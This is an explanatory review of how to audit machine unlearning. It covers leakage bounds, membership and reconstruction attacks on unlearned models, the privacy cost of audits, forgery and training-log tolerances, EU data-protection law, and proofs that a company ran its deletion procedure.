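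An auditor with both sets of weights could do at least as well as this attacker. Information decomposition and the Information Difference Index both require features from both models, so an audit meant to protect one person can increase the risk to everyone else in the training data. This is a good reason to control who holds the two versions and for how long, but it does not justify refusing all audits, because customers who used the service before and after the deletion can already compare its answers.

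### Can an auditor manage with less?

If nobody can train a reference, Jeon and colleagues suggest using any reasonable model in its place. Write $\mathrm{IDI}(u)$ and $\mathrm{IDI}(s)$ for the ordinary index values of the unlearned model and the substitute, both measured against a retrained reference. The index measured against the substitute is then

$$\mathrm{IDI}_s(u) = \frac{\mathrm{IDI}(u) - \mathrm{IDI}(s)}{1 - \mathrm{IDI}(s)}.$$

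This formula keeps the methods in the same order as long as the substitute holds less information about the forget set than the original model does, but it changes their scores, as these CIFAR-100 results show. Each of the last four columns uses a different reference.

| Method | Retrained reference | COLA | Last 10 layers retrained | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.680 | 0.481 |
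| SalUn | 0.529 | 0.546 | 0.614 | 0.373 |
| SCRUB | 0.339 | 0.363 | 0.458 | 0.121 |
| COLA | −0.038 | 0 | 0.150 | −0.381 |

The fine-tuned substitute, which used a higher learning rate than the fine-tuning in the first row, had kept about a quarter of the extra information, so it makes SCRUB look almost three times as good as it is. To correct for this, an auditor would need to know $\mathrm{IDI}(s)$, which requires the missing reference. A substitute is useful for choosing between unlearning methods, but not for deciding whether one company's model passes. A company allowed to choose its own substitute could pick one that had forgotten very little and get a score near zero.

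Running the audit on the company's premises is more promising. The auditor brings the code for the measures, the company provides the models and data on its own machines, and only the results leave the building. This addresses the fear of theft and much of the concern about trade secrets. It also limits the privacy risk because, by the data processing inequality, a pass-or-fail verdict contains at most 1 bit of information about everything the auditor saw, including both models and the retain set. In its *Call for participants* for a workshop, the European Commission asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", a term that suggests a similar arrangement.

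On-site audits still need skilled inspectors, and the auditor has to trust that the company has loaded the right model and data. These audits can't supply a missing reference. Unlike the other two workarounds, though, they can fill all the remaining columns for which the company still has the material.

Goel and colleagues suggest that their decomposition could also work with only the model's scores for each possible next token, or the resulting log probabilities. This is plausible for language models because the output layer multiplies the final features by a matrix with one row per token. With 4,096 features and 32,000 tokens, the complete scores give 32,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns, so they normally determine the features. A logistic regression trained on the scores could then extract anything that one trained on the final features could.

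Converting scores to probabilities loses only information about any constant added to every score. This loss is behind the theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Image classifiers lose far more information when they convert their final features to scores. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 has 512 final features but only ten scores, so many different sets of features produce the same scores.

The calculation also requires complete scores from both the original and the unlearned model, but commercial interfaces usually return only text or the few most likely tokens. A company that provided all the scores would reveal almost as much as if it provided the final features. Even then, the auditor would not have the features from earlier layers, where generative probes recovered answers that no longer appeared in the outputs.

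## How much can be established from a deployed model's outputs alone?

Most people who want to check a deletion can only send inputs to the deployed model and read its answers. Those answers can't contain more information about the deleted data than the weights do, but for deep networks the known upper limits on that information are thousands of nats. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues derived a tighter limit for a fixed number of queries.

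### A limit that grows with the number of queries

Suppose a company corrects its model's weights and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and someone then sends the model a fixed list of inputs. Let $\Delta f$ contain the differences between the corrected network's outputs and the retrained reference's, before any noise. Let $J$ contain the gradients of those outputs, which show how each output changes with each weight. Noise in the weights then produces noise in the outputs with covariance of about $J\Sigma J^T$. If both networks have the same noise and gradients, the answers contain at most

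$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta f^{T}\,(J\Sigma J^{T})^{-1}\,\Delta f\big]$$

nats about the forget set, averaged over forget sets and seeds. (The paper's version omits the ½ and adds a term for differences in the noise.)

The formula has the same form as the bound on the weights, but it sums over the outputs someone has seen, which are usually far fewer than the weights. Shifts in the weights that leave those outputs unchanged contribute nothing. For the network with a million weights, each shifted from the reference by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the bound on the weights was 5,000 nats. A query with one output combines all the shifts into a single number, and if the output's gradient is unrelated to the shifts, the bound for that answer is typically 0.005 nats. For a thousand such queries, the bound is about 5 nats.

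An attacker can learn much more by choosing queries carefully. If a query's gradient points exactly along the shifts, the bound for that one answer is the full 5,000 nats. Golatkar and colleagues also warn about inputs with very small gradients, because the noise barely affects their outputs and so hides little.

The bound was tested on networks fine-tuned on 500 images, 25 of which were then deleted. At the same test error, the bound for one query was far lower than the bound for the weights. Queries with deleted images could reveal more than queries with retained or unseen ones. It remained an open question whether an attacker with unlimited queries could always work out the exact weights.

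"Black-box" here describes only the attacker's access. Whoever computes the bound needs the retrained reference, the gradients and the covariance of the noise, so a company could compute and publish the bound, but a customer could not check it.

### From guesses to a bound on ε

Auditors can also work in the opposite direction and prove that a model reveals at least a certain amount. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between unlearning and retraining, and one such outcome is a membership test answering "yes". Let TPR be the share of unlearned models for which the test answers "yes", and FPR the share of reference models for which it does. Then TPR is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$, and applying the same reasoning to "no" gives a second limit. Together they imply

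$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},\; \log\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 unlearned models and 1,000 reference models, and the test is positive for 200 of the first and 10 of the second. With $\delta$ at zero, the two terms are $\ln 20 = 3.0$ and $\ln(0.99/0.8) = 0.21$, so the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the larger, 3.0. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor can be 95% confident that TPR is at least 17.6% and FPR at most 1.8%, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.26. A company that had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 1 with $\delta$ at zero would have broken its promise.

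This method needs very many runs to prove a large $\varepsilon$, since even an error-free test leaves some doubt about the true error rates. In an experiment by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, 200,000 test points could not raise the bound above 10.2. Their main audit gets around this by asking many questions in each run. If three of six batches took part in training, there are 20 possible combinations. With $\delta$ at zero, each unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of the same reference, so any two are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and the auditor can name the right combination with probability at most

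$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}.$$

An auditor who is right half the time has shown that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.47. With 4,500 batches there are more than $10^{1350}$ combinations, so a few runs can be enough to prove that $\varepsilon$ is very large.

For methods without a guarantee, the researchers trained a small CIFAR-100 network and treated 4,500 training images as separate batches. They used 50 runs to learn how the model's confidence in each image depends on whether the image was used in training. In ten further runs, they guessed the status of 3,000 images and abstained on the rest. They also trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and deleted the lines of 33 of the 300 roles. The table shows the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. In the "separate classes" column, the deleted and retained images came from mostly different classes.

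| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Training in reverse on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based correction with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based method estimates the forget set's influence on the weights and subtracts it. Its guarantee was proved for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, but a deep network's loss is not convex. This method had the highest bound in the audit's table, which shows that the guarantee is of little use outside the conditions of its proof.

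Low bounds are harder to interpret. Training in reverse looks almost perfect on Shakespeare and terrible on CIFAR-100. The audit also found a bound of about zero for Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, even with settings where the theory guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which is no protection. The noise may protect far better than the proof guarantees, or the attack may be too weak to find the leak. In a convex problem with a single weight, a method with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 5 had a lower bound of 1.45. The main test also doesn't extend well to a $\delta$ above zero, since with 4,500 batches even a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$ makes the bound useless.

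Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe their access as black-box because the auditor does not inspect the training or unlearning program. But the auditor must run both programs repeatedly on chosen data, with known starting weights and a known data order. The audit of the noisy method used 100 test runs, after 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 combinations. An auditor could test a company's procedure this way if the company cooperated, but could not use the method to test a single deployed model through its public interface.

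### Records that are easiest to recognise

An average over randomly chosen records can hide serious leaks, because models memorise unusual records much more strongly than ordinary ones. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack called RULI that targets those unusual records in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They first ran a standard membership attack on CIFAR-10 to find "vulnerable" images that the original model had clearly memorised and "protected" ones that it had not. Then they measured how many deleted images RULI identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of images that had never been in the training data.

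| Method | Random images | Vulnerable images, deleted together with protected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning small weights, then fine-tuning | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% |
| Training in reverse, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.8% |
| Training in reverse and on the retain set at once | 4% | 18.5% |

These rates are imprecise, because 1% of a few hundred images is only a handful. If they were exact, 22.8% would imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.1 relative to models that had unlearned other images but never seen the target. In the averages over ten runs with SCRUB, which are more reliable, an older attack identified 1.1% of images chosen at random from one class and 8.6% of vulnerable images. RULI identified 1.7% and 11.8%, so the choice of records mattered more than the choice of attack.

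RULI also tests whether someone can distinguish the model's output on a deleted image after unlearning from its output after retraining. For the pruning method, this test was right 81.1% of the time, while the membership attack was right only 54.4%. Pruning probably changes the model in the same way whatever the company deletes, and an auditor who looks only for differences from retraining could mistake that change for a leak.

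The membership attack queries only the final unlearned model, but it compares the outputs with those of surrogate models, which the attacker trains and then applies unlearning to in order to imitate the company's model. Naderloui and colleagues used 90 surrogates for images and 60 for small language models. On the language models, the attack found up to 54% of deleted seven-token sequences at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The attacker needs similar training data and must know both the training and unlearning algorithms. The comparison with retraining also requires a retrained model, so Naderloui and colleagues assign that test to the company. They think such record-by-record attacks may be impractical for large language models, because each surrogate would require another expensive training run.

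### Comparing answers before and after deletion

Someone who queried the model before and after a deletion can subtract one set of outputs from the other. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, try to reconstruct the deleted records from that difference. The auditor requested the deletion and still has the records. For CIFAR-10, the auditor sends 250 images to both versions of the model and gets 2,500 differences, one per class for each image. A neural network turns these differences into a picture, and the audit score is the picture's cosine similarity to the deleted image, where 1 is a perfect match.

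When Wang and colleagues deleted 20 CIFAR-10 images, the average similarity was 0.97, but it was 0.17 for two images from STL-10, another photo dataset. A single deleted image was generally easier to reconstruct than several, because the differences combine the effects of all the deletions.

Wang and colleagues interpret a higher similarity score as more information removed, but the score does not measure how much remains. To a first approximation, removing a tenth of a picture's influence changes the outputs in the same pattern as removing all of it, but by a tenth as much. A network trained to recognise the pattern might reconstruct the picture in both cases. Changing only a classifier's final layer also produces large output differences, although the internal features stay the same.

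The method needs more than saved answers. To train the reconstruction network, the auditor simulates many deletions by adjusting the original weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss $\ell$ on each record:

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{x \in U}\nabla \ell(x;\theta),$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $m$ is the number in the forget set $U$. This avoids training surrogates from scratch, but it requires the original model's weights and gradients, or a good copy of the model. A customer with only a web interface has neither.

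### Repeated questions and altered images

A language model chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Most unlearning tests switch this randomness off and always take the most likely token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask the question $k$ times and keep the most revealing answer. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely answer $j$ matches the deleted information, their measure is

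$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big].$$

In practice, they generate a larger number of answers, $n$, and calculate the average over every possible selection of $k$. If the score is simply yes or no and $c$ answers leak, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 0.02 and leak@64 is 0.79. A test that checks only the most likely answer could easily miss this leak.

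The measure rose sharply with $k$ for nearly all the unlearning methods tested on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. One reason is that unlearning often suppresses only the first revealing token. If the model outputs that token anyway, it assigns much higher probability to the rest of the deleted answer.

However, repeated sampling also gives a model that never saw the data more chances to guess correctly. One question in MUSE is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The most likely answer from the reference model, which was retrained without the data, was nonsense, but the most revealing of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. The same was true of the models treated with three unlearning methods. An auditor without the reference model would have counted the correct answer as a leak in all three.

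Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model against its own most revealing answers, which reduced leakage on TOFU to almost zero, even with 128 samples. A model that never trained on TOFU's deleted authors still answers some questions about them correctly, so a score near zero may be lower than retraining would produce.

Of the tests in this section, leak@k comes closest to requiring only black-box access. The auditor needs only the questions, the correct answers, a way to score the replies and permission to send many queries. The auditor doesn't have to train surrogate models, but can't tell a leak from a lucky guess without a retrained reference model.

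Altering the input is another way to look for information that the usual tests miss. *The Unseen Threat* reports that unlearned image classifiers can still recognise slightly altered copies of deleted images that a retrained model misclassifies. This could mean the unlearning method suppressed the model's knowledge of the exact image but not of very similar ones.

If the deployed model recognises a few altered images that a retrained model doesn't, that does not prove it retains information about the deleted data, because separately retrained models also disagree with each other. Suppose half of all retrained models recognise a certain altered image, depending on the seed. For any two retrained models, there is then a one-in-four chance that the first recognises the image and the second doesn't. With 20 such images and independent results, the chance of at least one such disagreement is 99.7%.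 A fair test fixes the alterations in advance and compares recognition rates across several retrained models, so it requires much more than the deployed model's outputs.

### The privacy cost of a query-only audit

Even a well-designed audit can expose the people whose data remains in the training set (the retain set). *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) studies a company that may cheat and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retain set. The company makes a fraction $\eta$ of the required change to the weights, ranging from $\eta = 0$ (no change) to $\eta = 1$ (complete unlearning).

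Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the audit passes incomplete unlearning, and $\alpha'$ the probability that it fails complete unlearning. Let $\beta$ be the auditor's advantage at guessing whether one particular record is in the retain set, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right. Tang and colleagues prove that

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha') - \text{error terms}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\|g\|}{\|G\|}.$$

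Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the retained record, and $G$ is the sum of the gradients on the deleted records. $\rho$, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two align after adjusting for the curvature of the loss. In words, the more reliably an audit detects incomplete unlearning, the more it must reveal about whether certain records are in the retain set.

Deleting a record shifts the weights in a direction set by its gradient. If a retained record and the forget set shift the weights in similar directions, any query that detects one shift also detects the other. Suppose a company must delete five nearly identical photographs while a sixth stays in the data. The gradients align, so $\rho$ is 1, and $G$ is five times as long as $g$. If the company does nothing, $\kappa$ is 0.2. An audit that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction then gives the auditor an advantage of at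 least 0.18 in guessing whether the sixth photograph is in the data, ignoring the error terms. If the company removes 80% of the five photographs' influence, the remainder equals the influence of one photograph, so $\kappa$ is 1 and an equally accurate audit gives an advantage of at least 0.9.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the weights, and the company unlearns with a one-step correction.
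- The auditor sees the model's output probabilities with fresh Gaussian noise added to each answer.
- The auditor knows the forget set but chooses queries without knowing the target record.
- The company reveals no weights or gradients.

The third assumption matters because an auditor who knew the retained records could design queries that avoid revealing anything about them. Tang and colleagues answer that such an auditor would already have the information the audit is supposed to protect. That is a good reply in the case of an outside auditor, but a regulator might lawfully hold the retained records.

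They conclude that the error terms become negligible as the number of training records $n$ grows. But for a fixed forget set, the change the auditor is trying to detect also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With a fixed number of queries and fixed noise, $\alpha+\alpha'$ therefore approaches 1, and the main term vanishes too. The result is most convincing for retained records that closely resemble the deleted ones, because the main error in the lemma behind the theorem contains the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is zero when the gradients align perfectly.

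The convex experiments, on a small four-class problem, fit this reading. Most retained records were barely aligned with the forget set, but a few were strongly aligned with it. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the data, the worst-affected record had a $\kappa$ of about 0.2 or more. The measured advantage was consistently above the theoretical minimum. Noisier answers did not improve the trade-off, because they made the audit less accurate as well, and the auditor could compensate for the noise by asking more questions.

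Tang and colleagues then tested neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They trained 128 surrogates on shopping records, with forget sets of 1,000 records, and 32 ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, with forget sets of 500. To simulate cheating, they stopped unlearning early. As the number of queries rose from 1 to 30, the audit made fewer errors and the auditor gained a larger advantage at guessing membership. At the same audit accuracy, SalUn revealed more about retained records than training in reverse did. Deleting images from a single class also revealed more than deleting random ones, presumably because the remaining images of that class resemble the deleted ones. The researchers calculated these results from bell curves fitted to the surrogates' answers, so they describe what an ideal auditor could infer.

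The trade-off applies to an auditor who sees the individual answers, not to one who receives only the pass-or-fail verdict of an on-site audit.

### What outputs can refute and what they cannot confirm

A single output can refute a claim of deletion if the auditor knows how a retrained model would behave. Suppose a customer's file contained a random ten-digit number that appears nowhere else. A model trained without the file has a one in ten billion chance of producing the number in a single attempt, and about one in 78 million in 128 attempts. If the deployed model produces the number from a prompt that doesn't contain it, the company has not removed the file's influence. The auditor doesn't need surrogates or a retrained reference, but must be certain that no copy of the number remains in the retain set.

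A model can often infer most personal data from other records, so to show that an answer comes from the deleted records, the auditor needs a reference model retrained without them, or good surrogates for one. With access to the company's training and unlearning programs, the auditor can also refute a promised $\varepsilon$.

An auditor cannot confirm that deleted information is gone by checking a model's outputs, however many show no trace of it. The auditor might plant random strings in the training data, request their deletion and find that the model no longer produces them, but other records may behave differently. In an MNIST experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model stopped responding to planted trigger images but still classified about 80% of the genuine deleted images correctly. It did about as well on unseen images, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the model retained information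 about the deleted ones, and neither does the loss of the trigger response.

An auditor cannot tell from the answers alone what system produced them. A company can leave the model's weights unchanged and add a filter that blocks questions about people whose data was deleted. It can also recognise an auditor's queries and send them to a different model from the one its customers use.

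## Does full access to the weights prove that the data was deleted?

An auditor who holds the weights doesn't have to worry about filters that hide what a model knows. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even the weights cannot prove deletion. Their argument has three steps:

1. Different datasets can produce the same weights.
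2. The weights therefore cannot show which dataset produced them.
3. "Unlearned" can therefore describe only the procedure a company ran, so an auditor has to check the procedure.

One analogy compares a trained network to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and the builder used only one, the builder can return the spare to whichever friend wants a block back and leave the castle unchanged. Nobody can tell by inspecting the castle whose block is in it.

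### Can different datasets produce the same weights?

For simple models, they clearly can. If the model is the mean of 100 numbers, any 100 numbers that add up to 1,205 give 12.05. For neural networks, Thudi and colleagues rely on the fact that each training step averages the updates from a batch of $b$ records. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from one record. The probability that a batch's update is at least a distance $t$ from the population average is then at most

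$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,t^2}.$$

Each record matters less as batches grow. Thudi and colleagues conclude that, with large enough batches, training runs on two datasets with no records in common can match at every step to within any tolerance above zero.

The theorem is more limited than this suggests. Even if $\sigma^2$ is only 0.0001, the inequality guarantees a 99% chance of being within a millionth of the average only for batches of at least ten billion records. The theorem also assumes that the company can choose its batch size and keep collecting new data, so it doesn't show that a match exists for the dataset a company actually has. The inequality overstates the batch size needed, though. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues matched single training steps to within about $10^{-6}$ without the deleted record, using batches of 1,000.

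Exact matches are much rarer. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, the data points that exactly reproduce another point's update form a set of measure zero, so a point drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. Allowing a small error still leaves the set highly constrained. But real datasets contain duplicates, which reproduce the update exactly. The first step of the argument is therefore correct, although an exact match may be hard to find for most records.

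### How exact must the match be?

Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to training logs, which record the batch used at each step and the resulting weights. With a log, an auditor can repeat each step and compare the new weights with the logged ones. But the two differ slightly even when the log is genuine, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a graphics processor adds them.

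*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these honest differences by repeating training steps ten times and recording the largest distance between the logged and recomputed weights. The table gives orders of magnitude for a small digit-recognition network with batches of 100.

| Settings | Same type of processor | Different type of processor |
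|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

Lower numerical precision increased the differences. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, they reached 0.0006 on a network of 5.7 million weights.

A dishonest company can forge evidence of unlearning, but Suliman and colleagues found that known forgeries usually produce much larger errors than honest recomputation does. At standard precision, forgeries covering a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest recomputation. Some forgeries of a single record produced errors close to those of honest recomputation, mainly with bfloat16, but not consistently throughout training.

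The right tolerance depends on the hardware. An auditor who sets it at $10^{-8}$ after testing one type of processor could reject a genuine log from another type, where differences reach $10^{-6}$. Baluta and colleagues, whose position Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error. Zero tolerance works only if the auditor has the original hardware, software and random seeds. With those, a log is considerably better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggest. An auditor who has only the final weights can't use this defence because there are no steps to repeat.

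### Possible is not the same as probable

Weights that both datasets could have produced can still be strong evidence about which one did, and the second step of the argument overlooks this. Suppose a company publishes a mean of 12.05 and claims to have deleted a number whose removal would change the mean from 12.05 to 12.00. If the company adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the mean before publishing it, the published value is almost equally likely whether or not the number was deleted. If the standard deviation is 0.005, deletion is still possible, but the published value is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely if the company kept the number, so its claim is not credible.

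To make this calculation, the auditor has to know how much noise the company added and what retraining would have produced. The third step therefore holds even for certified methods, because someone still has to verify that the company used them. Lin and colleagues likewise assume that an auditor cannot observe $\varepsilon$ directly and can only test it statistically.

They also argue that a company could, in principle, sample its retained data in a way that reproduces the whole distribution of weights that training with the deleted data produced. This would undermine definitions that compare distributions if the company could choose the reference procedure freely. But such a sampling scheme has to depend on the deleted records, and Golatkar and colleagues require a reference procedure that does not depend on those records.

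### What can someone extract, and how was the model made?

Researchers who measure information reply to Thudi and colleagues that the question is leakage, meaning what someone can learn from the model, rather than provenance, meaning how the company made it. If the weights are equally probable with and without a record, they carry no information about whether the record was used, so neither an auditor nor an attacker can establish the model's history from them. Thudi and colleagues themselves suggest that a training run may leak less about the particular records used if other data could easily have produced the same run.

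A company can ignore a deletion request and still have a model that reveals nothing about the record. Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of 100 records, 80 of which are "yes" votes. Someone asks the company to delete one record, and it does nothing. At least 79 of the other 99 records are "yes" votes, so the model would output "yes" whatever that record contained, and even if it had never existed. The unaltered model therefore contains exactly 0 bits about that record for anyone who knows the other 99.

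If a company retrains from scratch but a near-duplicate of the deleted photograph remains in the retain set, the model may reveal almost everything the photograph showed, even though the company followed the procedure.

| | Unaltered majority vote | Retrained model with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company carry out the deletion procedure? | no | yes |
| Residual information | 0 | 0 |
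| Can someone still obtain the deleted information? | no | yes |

Residual information is zero in both cases because both models match their retrained references. An auditor who cares about exposure therefore also has to measure the total information the model reveals about the deleted data, including what comes from the retain set. Neither measurement can show whether the company ignored a deletion request, which may matter to a regulator even if nobody's data leaked.

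### The test in European data protection law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

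This question is mainly about leakage, and concerns total information more than residual information. The majority-vote model would pass the test, but the retrained model could fail because the remaining photograph shows the same person. The test applies to every individual, so low average leakage is not enough if the model has memorised one unusual record.

The Opinion supports white-box testing. It tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, and it notes that measures applied to outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. A company that changed only the final layer, as Jeon and colleagues did in their experiment, could therefore pass query-based tests and still fail the legal test. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The Opinion sets no limit in bits, but it lists metrics on the likelihood of re-identification among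 the documents that authorities should ideally look for.

How a model was trained still matters legally. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that a company took effective measures to make its model anonymous, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. If the company trained on personal data unlawfully, the authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. In deciding what is proportionate, the authority may consider whether the company can fix the problem by retraining. If the finished model is anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation no longer applies to its operation, but the authority can still take action over how it was trained.

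The Opinion defines anonymity but sets no test for individual deletion requests. It mentions unlearning in a list of voluntary safeguards, where the EDPB suggests letting people report memorised data so that companies can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques. Still, if someone can extract a person's data from a model, it is hard to see how the company could claim to have erased that data.

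The EDPB has since begun to revise its approach. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, states that whether data is anonymous may vary from one entity to another. The draft takes account of the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, according to the Maltese authority IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says the final version should replace a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, which Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to consult. If applied to models, this approach could make the same model personal data for a company that holds the weights but anonymous for a customer who can only send queries.

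### Is the audited model the one in use?

Even a perfect audit covers only the model the auditor examined. The company may later fine-tune that model, filter its outputs, replace it, or quantize it, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

By the data processing inequality, compressing a model or filtering its outputs cannot add information about the forget set, as long as the company doesn't use the deleted data to do it. An upper limit on the information in the audited weights therefore also applies to the compressed or filtered model. If a probe finds nothing in the audited weights, however, it might still find something after these changes, because processing can make existing information easier to read.

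A certificate that a model is close to the retrained reference may not hold after the weights are rounded either, since rounding can move them away from that reference. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a new certificate after any repair or re-encoding that changes the model to be released.

To check which model is in use, an auditor can compare its answers with those of the audited copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this method on language models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. In earlier work, text classifiers could tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, the accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares the distributions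 of two sets of answers. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. Its false alarm rate was also set to 5%, so it was often no better than chance.

Telling an unlearned model from the original may be just as hard, because the two should behave alike except on the deleted data. Questions about the deleted data would help only if the company did not route them to the audited model.

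Differences in the answers don't prove dishonesty. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. However, *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which the software running a model changed its outputs even though the weights and settings were the same. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that compare a service with a single reference set-up, because they can flag an honest provider's change of deployment as a different model.

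### Proofs of what a company ran

If the procedure matters, a company can try to prove that it ran the right one. One way is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a computation was carried out correctly, which can keep the data and the weights secret. Another is to use trusted hardware, where a protected part of a processor runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran, called an attestation.

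Tang and colleagues describe an unlearning protocol by Weng and colleagues that uses trusted hardware, and another by Eisenhofer and colleagues that combines short cryptographic proofs with hash chains, which make later changes to a record detectable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge framework that is also designed to resist forged evidence.

The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the computation they require. Cai and colleagues report that even proving that a large language model computed its answers correctly adds substantial overhead. Training takes far more computation than answering a question, so proving a whole retraining run would be harder still. Thudi and colleagues expect verification to be too demanding for ordinary users and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them. Trusted hardware slows computation less, but it requires specific equipment and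 the provider's cooperation, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

Trusted hardware could also help show that the weights being served are the ones that were audited. The auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited weights, and the hardware can attest that it is serving weights with the same fingerprint. The attestation has to cover every route by which the service answers customers' questions.

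Proving how a model was trained does not measure what it leaks. A company could validly prove that it had retrained only the final layer, which removes nothing from the internal features. A proof that a company trained on a particular dataset also does not show where the data came from, so Thudi and colleagues want controls on the data's origin in addition to verifiable computation. Neither would measure how much a near-duplicate in the retain set reveals about the deleted data.

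A proof can also be valid when the published result contains numerical errors. Suppose a company keeps the total of its 100 numbers, 1,205, and rounds it to a whole number after every deletion. It deletes ten records of 12.4 each. The true total is now 1,081, but the company's total is 1,085, so it publishes a mean of 12.06 instead of 12.01. The proof would still be valid, because it confirms that the company ran its program correctly and the rounding is part of the program.

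Zhao and colleagues address this by checking the finished model against the retain set. For models whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ in every direction, the distance between the released weights $\tilde\theta$ and the retrained weights $\theta^R$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^R\| \le \frac{g}{\mu},$$

where $g$ is the size of the loss gradient on the retain set, evaluated at the released weights. For a mean, the loss can be half the average squared distance to the numbers, so $\mu$ is 1 and the gradient is the difference between the published and true means. The company that published 12.06 would get a bound of about 0.04.

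The check doesn't require training the reference or knowing how the company arrived at its weights. For this class of models, full access to the weights and the retain set is therefore enough to prove that a model is close to what retraining would give, which limits the scope of Thudi and colleagues' conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also developed a version for long series of deletions. For a model with $d$ features, updating the certificate takes on the order of $d^2$ operations per deletion, compared with $d^3$ for rebuilding it. In their experiments, this version prevented releases that a check of the company's own stored equations would have wrongly approved.

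The bound does not cover deep networks as a whole because they are not convex. Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a simple final layer on top of features from a frozen model with 3 billion parameters. If the deleted records had helped to train the frozen model, the certificate would not cover any information about them that remained there.
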